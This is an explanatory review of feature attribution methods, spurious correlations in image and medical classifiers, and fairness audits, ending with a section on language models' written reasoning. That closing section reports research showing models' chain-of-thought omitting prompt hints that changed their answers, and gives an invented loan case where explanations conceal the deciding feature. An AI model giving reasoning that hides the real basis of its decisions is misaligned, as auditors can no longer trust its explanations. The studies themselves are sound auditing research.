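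Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they start from the same baseline. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because only that feature limits the output. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but they argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, but that four other sets of conditions do single out the method. Choosing between the two answers in an audit still requires someone to decide which conditions matter.

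### Snow, email headers and horses

The early successes of attribution involved features that were easy to recognize once a heatmap or list of words highlighted them. In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

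Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs, and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After |
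|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The improvement is large, but the test was fairly easy. Nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. The study had no comparison group that only looked at the photographs again.

Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a classifier that sorted online newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it was using words from the email headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on ordinary websites about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored 88.6% on the held-back posts and 69.0%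 on the websites. People with no expertise in machine learning could usually pick the version that did better on the websites by looking at the explanations, whereas choosing by accuracy on the held-back posts would have favored the other one.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier that recognized horses very well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They traced its output back through the model step by step, dividing it among the pixels to produce a heatmap. For some horse photographs, the heatmap was brightest over a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The tags entered the collection by accident. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the organizers collected the images automatically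 from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifier by editing photographs. Its "horse" prediction became much weaker when they cut the tag out of horse photographs, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected its prediction. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to count around 1900 but was responding to people's body language.

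Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps. It found the source tags without help. It also found a pattern that people had missed when they looked through the heatmaps. Software had added borders to make the pictures square, and the neural network partly recognized airplanes by these borders, which were mostly plain blue in airplane pictures.

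### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In these successes, someone looked at the right images and saw that something was wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to every image of one class.

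To check whether a model had learned to use the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes, which is in effect a paired test. They called a model *spurious* (faulty) if adding the signal moved more than 85% of the images into the signal's class, and *normal* (sound) if none of the three signals moved more than 10%. They then used three measures to compare heatmaps from faulty and sound models.

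- *Known-signal detection* compares a faulty model's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares heatmaps from faulty and sound models for ordinary images. A high score is bad, because someone who looked only at ordinary images would get no warning.
- *False alarm* compares heatmaps from faulty and sound models for images containing the signal. A high score is bad, because a sound model would look faulty.

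Each score measures how similar two images are. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for bone age. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of an image, each with a little noise added. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that keeps only positive signals.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
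|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they rarely highlighted the blur. They also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the sound models' heatmaps with an ideal heatmap showing only the signal, and the similarity scores for bone age were between 0.46 and 0.61. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for sound models and 0.71 for faulty ones, so a bright spot over the tag was no evidence that the model relied on it.

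The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the heatmaps from faulty and sound models differed. But an engineer usually has only one model and would not know which differences matter.

Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people is better evidence about this. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious signals. Each participant saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, *concept scores*, *influential examples*, or only the model's predictions. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as floppy ears or a tag. Influential examples are the training images that most affected a prediction.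 The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people who had not been warned to reject the faulty models, but every kind lowered their median rating of a faulty model from 4 to 3. With heatmaps or concept scores, their median rating of a sound model stayed at 4. These people seem to have become less confident without finding a reason to reject the model. Even among people who had been warned, only those with concept scores gave the faulty models a median rating below the middle of the scale.

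This result fits with the wolf experiment better than it first appears, because snow is easy to see and name, and Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal with heatmaps if they pick images that contain it. They did not test LIME or SHAP, so the study is only indirect evidence about those methods. They also cite research showing that developers can deliberately make explanations misleading.

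### Information that people cannot see

Heatmaps may contain more information than people can use. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human participants with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell faulty models from sound ones using explanations from the other 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

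| Correct judgments | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential examples | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

The ranges cover three signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise. For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was almost always right, even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have revealed that the models were faulty.

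They also criticize the three measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In their test, ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished the two. This is a good reason to give the study of 200 people more weight than the similarity scores.

The classifier had seen 70 models with the same planted signal, although the paper's title says that some explanations may be effective for detecting "unknown" spurious correlations. An auditor with one hospital model and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such examples to learn from. The two papers are therefore compatible. Cardozo and colleagues show that heatmaps can carry traces of a faulty model, but auditors so far have no good way to read them without already knowing the fault.

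### Why zero credit does not mean no effect

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a mathematical limit on what even a perfect reader could learn from attributions. The limit applies to every method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

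The problem appears even when a lender uses a single feature. Suppose that feature is distance from the city center, applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 10 kilometers, and one applicant lives at 5 kilometers. Since there is only one feature, a complete method must assign it the applicant's score minus the average score.

| How the lender scores people | Credit for distance | If the applicant moves slightly farther out |
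|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 0 | The score stays the same |
| The distance | 0 | The score rises |
| 10 minus the distance | 0 | The score falls |
| 5 up to 7 km, 15 beyond that | −3 | The score stays the same |

Distance gets an attribution of zero for the first three lenders, even though each treats it differently. The fourth lender treats the applicant exactly as the first does, but distance gets −3 because of how the fourth lender scores people who live farther away. The example extends by linearity to lenders that add other features to the score.

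The theorem generalizes this. Suppose an auditor uses attributions to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a case, such as "distance has no effect" and "distance raises the score". Let *specificity* be the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and *sensitivity* the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each for the model where the auditor does worst. Then

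specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem applies when the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as neural networks are. It does not apply if the auditor knows that the model is linear. The lender's score is linear, so the attribution of −1 for district reliably indicates that moving to district 1 would raise the score. The yes-or-no decision is not linear, and for an applicant in district 0 with a payment record of 9, district gets a Shapley value of −5 percentage points even though the lender would approve that applicant in either district.

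Real models might avoid the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they do not show that a heatmap would fail to pick out a whole source tag.

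Bilodeau and colleagues point to the same mistake in a study of cancer trials. The study took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The rules may in fact have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone do not establish that.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the feature changed. If the output cannot change too abruptly, this is guaranteed to work with enough runs. In their example, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark. This is a paired test on a large scale, whereas the loan applicant's case needs only one extra run.

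### When two features carry the same information

Attributions can also change when a lender retrains its model without changing anyone's decision. Suppose the application form also records the applicant's nearest branch, *B*, which is always 1 in district 1 and 0 in district 0. The rules *R* + 2*Z* ≥ 7, *R* + 2*B* ≥ 7 and *R* + *Z* + *B* ≥ 7 approve the same people. For the refused applicant's score, the usual version of SHAP attributes −1 to district under the first rule, 0 under the second and −0.5 under the third. An auditor who checked only the attribution to district would clear a lender that used the second rule.

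Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features overlap like this, no ranking of features can at once match each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and order every feature without ties. One training run may rely more on district and the next on branch, so a ranking that matches both models has to change. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income alternate as the most important feature, so a lender that had to give refused applicants a reason might cite income after one training run and debt after the next.

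Caraker and colleagues go too far in calling the result of a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination a "coin flip". As they also say, SHAP correctly calculates the values for each model, so an audit of the model a lender is using now may be right, though it may be out of date once the lender retrains. They suggest averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which would show district and branch as tied. The average is useful for judging a way of building models, but most of those models had no part in refusing any particular applicant.

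### Planted signals in newer models

Recent experiments still mostly plant a known signal and check whether a method finds it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to some of the dog pictures in a training set, then put the same patch on test pictures of ships. Its method looks for the parts of training images that pushed the model toward a wrong answer. As the patch became more common in training, a growing share of the pixels the method highlighted most strongly fell inside it. The test used only five ship pictures at each patch frequency, and the researchers knew where to look, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find unknown signals.

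*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studied language models by planting actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicted whether the review was positive. The researchers then built an attribution method from the model's *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from one word to another. It separated the planted names from other words better than the existing methods they compared it with. The method also showed that the model began to form its prediction before the end of the review, which may help explain how a name can outweigh the rest of the text.

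Attribution may be more practical as a way to decide what to test next. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies this approach, using attributions to choose which parts of a text to alter and then checking whether the model's answer changes. False alarms matter less here, because the check will show that altering those features doesn't change the answer. Features that attribution misses are a bigger problem, because auditors may never test them. In the loan example, the attribution of −1 would lead an auditor to test the district.

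## Spurious correlations in image classifiers

One classifier recognized wolves by the snow in the picture, and another recognized horses by a source tag. People noticed these spurious correlations when explanations of the classifiers' decisions highlighted the snow and the tag. Researchers can also find such features without explaining how a model works, by checking which images it gets wrong.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

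To train a classifier, developers usually look for the model *f* with the lowest average error on *n* labeled examples:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its correct answer, and the loss ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from *y*ᵢ. Using any feature that helps to predict *y*ᵢ lowers the average loss, whether that feature is a sign of disease or a mark left by the scanner.

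The lender's rule could have come from old records in which everyone with *R* + 2*Z* of at least 7 repaid and everyone else defaulted, although district has no bearing on repayment among today's applicants. A rule that approves everyone with a payment record of 6 or more gets 10% of the old records wrong, while the rule with the two-point bonus gets them all right, so training favors the bonus. If the lender sets aside some of the old records as a test, the rule with the bonus scores 100% on those too, but it scores 90% on new applicants.

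### Pneumonia and the hospital

Medical studies often report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A program that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.861.

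The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, probably because telling the hospitals apart no longer helped. On images from Indiana University's hospitals, which had supplied no training images, its AUC was 0.815.

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

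Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in disease rates caused the problem by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
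| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from, although the Indiana results are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases.

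In the first experiment, the network trained on combined data from two hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was, if anything, better than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained at one hospital. The experiment therefore does not show that combining the data harmed patients elsewhere. The clearer harm was that the test score would have made the network look much more accurate than it was.

A model can rely on spurious features even when it is used only where developers trained it. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish without error between portable scans taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

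### Hip fractures and hospital records

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found that hip X-rays also contain a lot of information about hospital processes. Their networks identified the scanner model perfectly and often correctly predicted whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority. Their fracture detector had an AUC of 0.78.

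To find out what the fracture detector was using, researchers compared patients with fractures to patients without them, matching the two groups in more ways each time.

| How the comparison patients resembled those with fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Not matched | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department and other hospital records | 0.52 |

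By the last row, the detector performed about as well as chance. Adebayo and colleagues cite this as a case of a network relying on the scanner type. The evidence does not support a claim that specific, because the last step matched the scanner together with several other hospital variables and so cannot show how much each one mattered.

Such shortcuts are not inevitable. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, its AUC stayed at 0.99 even with the fullest matching, though there were fewer variables to match.

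Some features in the table, such as age and recent falls, are good reasons to suspect a fracture, but they can still cause problems in software that advises a doctor. A doctor who already knows the patient's age may count it twice if the detector's score also partly reflects age. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that combined the score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The formula's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. The loss was small, but the doctor would have no way of knowing which evidence the score already included.

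### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the collapse can be subtle. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

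The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

Testing at another hospital might not reveal this problem. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits common medical practice may work well at new sites and still be of little use. Doctors elsewhere also use chest drains, so the correlation would hold in their records. The model fails only on patients who don't yet have a drain, who are the ones it needs to find.

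### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In these medical cases, each model did well on average but badly for a group of patients. To study this under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appeared against water, and 95% of landbirds appeared against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on each background.

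They then calculated *worst-group accuracy*. If *a* is the misleading feature and *y* is the correct answer, each combination of the two forms a group, and the measure is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

min over (*a*, *y*) of P(*f*(*x*) = *y* | *a*, *y*).

A network trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by how common each group was in training. Its accuracy on the group it classified worst was 60.0%.

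For today's loan applicants, the lender's rule has an accuracy of 90% overall. The table shows its accuracy in each group.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 100% | 83% |
| District 0 | 75% | 100% |

The rule is least accurate for people in district 0 who would repay, a quarter of whom the lender refuses. An auditor who compared accuracy only by district or by protected group would miss this, because the rule is right for 90% of the people in each. The problem appears only when the auditor also separates people by whether they would repay. This is difficult for a real lender, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

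### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, changes what training rewards. It looks for the model with the lowest average error in its worst group:

minimize over *f* the maximum over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*).

A model that recognized birds only by their background would now do very badly, because it would get every waterbird on land wrong.

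This often fails with large neural networks, which can fit the training data perfectly. If the error is close to zero for every training image, it is also close to zero in the worst group, so there is little left to improve under the new goal. The network may have memorized the 56 unusual images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large weights or by stopping training early.

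| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Usual method, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Usual method, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The usual method did much worse when the network was prevented from fitting the training images perfectly, since a network that has to get some images wrong can keep its average error low by misclassifying more of the rarest group. The results were similar for a network that identified blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people in the training photographs were men, and the usual method's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Group DRO with early stopping raised this to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

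Group DRO requires someone to name the misleading feature and label it in the training data. The labels don't have to be perfect. Worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs was still 78.9% when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four distracting features. But a developer who had never thought of chest drains could not have used the method to protect patients who didn't have one.

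### Swapping the background

Low accuracy in one group does not prove that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, because that group's images may be harder to classify. Gale and colleagues' hip-fracture model, for example, detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones.

*Noise or Signal* (2020) isolates the effect of the background by pasting objects onto new ones. In one set of images, each object gets a background from another picture of the same kind of object. In the other set, the background is random. The *background gap* is

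accuracy with matching backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds.

Both sets involve cutting and pasting, so traces of the editing should not explain the gap. The paper also reports that models can often classify a picture from its background alone, which shows that backgrounds contain useful information. The gap is better evidence that models rely on backgrounds, because the object is visible in both sets.

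*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) extends the comparison of matching and random backgrounds to a scale of how unrelated the background is to the object. Recognition gets steadily worse as the background becomes less related. The controls were objects on plain black, plain white or random noise.

These experiments are paired tests for images. Editing an X-ray to look as if it came from a different hospital would be much harder, since Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital across most of the image.

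### Searching for groups that nobody labeled

The radiologist who noticed the chest drains had to look through the mistakes by eye. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. They grouped images for which the network computed similar lists of numbers just before its answer, then compared the groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. Someone looking at both groups would have had a good chance of spotting the difference.

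The same search worked poorly on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. Metal implants appeared in 29% of images in the high-error group and 26% in the low-error group, although the network did much better on images that contained them.

Such searches are called *slice discovery*. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used slice discovery to investigate why collapsed-lung models perform differently for men and women. The search again pointed to chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the prevalence of drains, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. An audit by sex alone would have found the gap but missed much of its cause.

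*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why these searches can miss some causes of errors. Developers train networks to ignore variations that don't help with the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine takes the image. A variation can therefore cause errors and yet be hard to see in the numbers that the search sorts. Auditors who split patients only by recorded characteristics can also miss the feature responsible, because hospitals may not record it.

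### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

"AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging" could not establish how the networks identified patients' race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. Hiding bone density made little difference to the networks' performance, and in most cases they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They could even identify race in images filtered so heavily that people could see no anatomy.

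The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so the experiment does not show that a network trained to diagnose disease relies on race. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of diagnostic networks, then tried to predict each patient's age, race and sex from the networks' internal numbers. Networks that made this easier also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlations the paper highlights ranged from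 0.59 to 0.82. This suggests that the networks used demographic information as a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence than a paired test, which would require changing only the patient's race in an X-ray.

### Does the correction survive at a new hospital?

Yang and colleagues then tried several methods of removing the shortcut, including group DRO. Another method trains the diagnostic network alongside a second network that predicts the patient's group, and penalizes the diagnostic network whenever that prediction is correct. On new images from the original source, these methods could close the gaps with little loss of overall performance.

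The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic that the researchers examined, networks that were fairer at the original site tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness at the original site was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Without data from the new hospital, choosing the network that encoded the least information about patients' demographics worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap.

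It would be easy to conclude that networks should contain no demographic information at all. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue against this. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. If a network's internal numbers follow the same pattern in both groups, it has to flag the same share of each. It must then make mistakes, and the two groups' error rates satisfy

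*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

where π₀ and π₁ are the disease rates. Here the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. A less drastic method requires the same pattern only among people with the same diagnosis, which lets the network flag more people in the group with more disease.

Parikh and colleagues tested both methods on data they had altered to increase the difference in rates. The drastic method widened the gap in error rates in four of five datasets of ordinary records. In the worst case, the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. With the other method, the gap was 0.03 and the AUC was 0.89.

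Parikh and colleagues' X-ray results count against removing demographic information less than their paper argues. For fluid in the lungs, even the drastic method halved the gap in error rates between men and women, from 0.10 to 0.05, while the AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. However, the reliability of a positive result came to differ more between the sexes. The method also left some information about sex behind, and they suspect that earlier successes came from similarly incomplete removal. Reducing unnecessary demographic information therefore seems useful, but removing all of it is risky when disease rates differ between groups.

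Training a classifier to ignore a spurious feature can help it work at new hospitals. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the choice often depends on whether the patient is well enough to stand. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network to ignore this direction, and it detected pneumonia better at outside hospitals.

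Researchers are still developing methods to remove demographic information from image classifiers. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) report removing 59% of the demographic structure in a network's internal representations, by their own measure, with a slight loss of AUC. They tested their method on 34,809 images from a single collection, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would perform across hospitals.

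### Models that learn from images and text

*Vision-language models* can rely on spurious correlations even though they learn from large collections of images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 kinds of spurious correlation from real images. The researchers started with questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used people, models and artificial images to find the errors caused by a misleading feature. The best model answered 37.1% of the final questions correctly. Because the questions were selected this way, that figure does not measure how often models fail on ordinary pictures. Further training on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of correlation that the training had not covered.

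Making models larger does not seem to be enough to stop them from relying on spurious correlations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger ones were 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but their worst-group accuracy was 4.2% lower on UrbanCars, a test in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. A developer who chose a model by its overall score could therefore end up with one that relied more on shortcuts.

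Researchers are applying the same tests to medical versions of these models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares how six of them perform on X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good overall accuracy can hide a severe drop in accuracy on particular diagnoses. The study addresses two weaknesses of earlier audits. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses, so a gap between groups could not come from one having harder cases. They also repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because labels in older collections came from written reports and sometimes described patients after treatment.

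### When removing a feature lowers accuracy

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting a spurious feature can make a model less accurate, and more so for some groups than others. This can happen even if the feature appears equally often with each correct answer, because a model with many parameters can fit the training data in many ways, and the available features affect which fit training produces.

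A small invented case shows how. Suppose the right score for a borrower is 2 × income + savings, but nobody in the training data has any savings. The data also include a neighborhood index, which happens to equal income + savings. Training methods often favor the formula with the smallest weights, measured by adding up their squares. With the index available, that formula is

income + index,

which equals 2 × income + savings and is right for everyone. Without the index, the formula is 2 × income. It is still right for people without savings, but it gives everyone with savings too low a score. The index was helpful only by luck. If it had equaled income − savings, deleting it would have made the scores more accurate.

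Khani and Liang also found that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another, and saw similar effects in experiments on toxic comments and photographs of celebrities. Their remedy, *robust self-training*, uses the original model to label additional examples, then uses those examples to train a new model that ignores the spurious feature. In the invented example, the original formula would give the right scores to new borrowers with savings, and the new model could learn from those scores that savings matter.

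All these methods detect mistakes, so they miss an objectionable feature that does predict the outcome. Suppose repayment among today's applicants followed *R* + 2*Z*, as it did in the old records. The lender's rule would then be 100% accurate in every group, and testing it on new applicants would only confirm this. But if people in district 0 defaulted more because of past discrimination, Hellman's objection to compounding injustice would still apply. Removing the two-point bonus and approving everyone with a payment record of 6 or more would lower accuracy to 90%, and the lender would refuse one in five of the district 1 applicants who would have repaid.

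## Reasoning text and internal representations of language models

An X-ray classifier gives only a score, but a language model can also write out reasons for its decision. An auditor could read this chain of thought and look for mentions of race or postcode. However, the text may leave out the feature that decided the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes it, they added text to the questions to suggest a particular answer. The suggestion significantly changed the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it.

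Such reasoning can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose a language model applies the rule in the loan example and explains each decision. When it refuses an applicant from district 0, it writes that a payment record of 5 is too low, which is true because applicants there need at least 7. When it approves an applicant from district 1, it writes that a payment record of 5 is good enough, which is also true. Neither explanation mentions the district, and an auditor who read only one of them would find nothing wrong.

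### Hiring prompts with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined the written reasons and internal workings of models that screen job applicants. They took 111 real IT résumés and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate.

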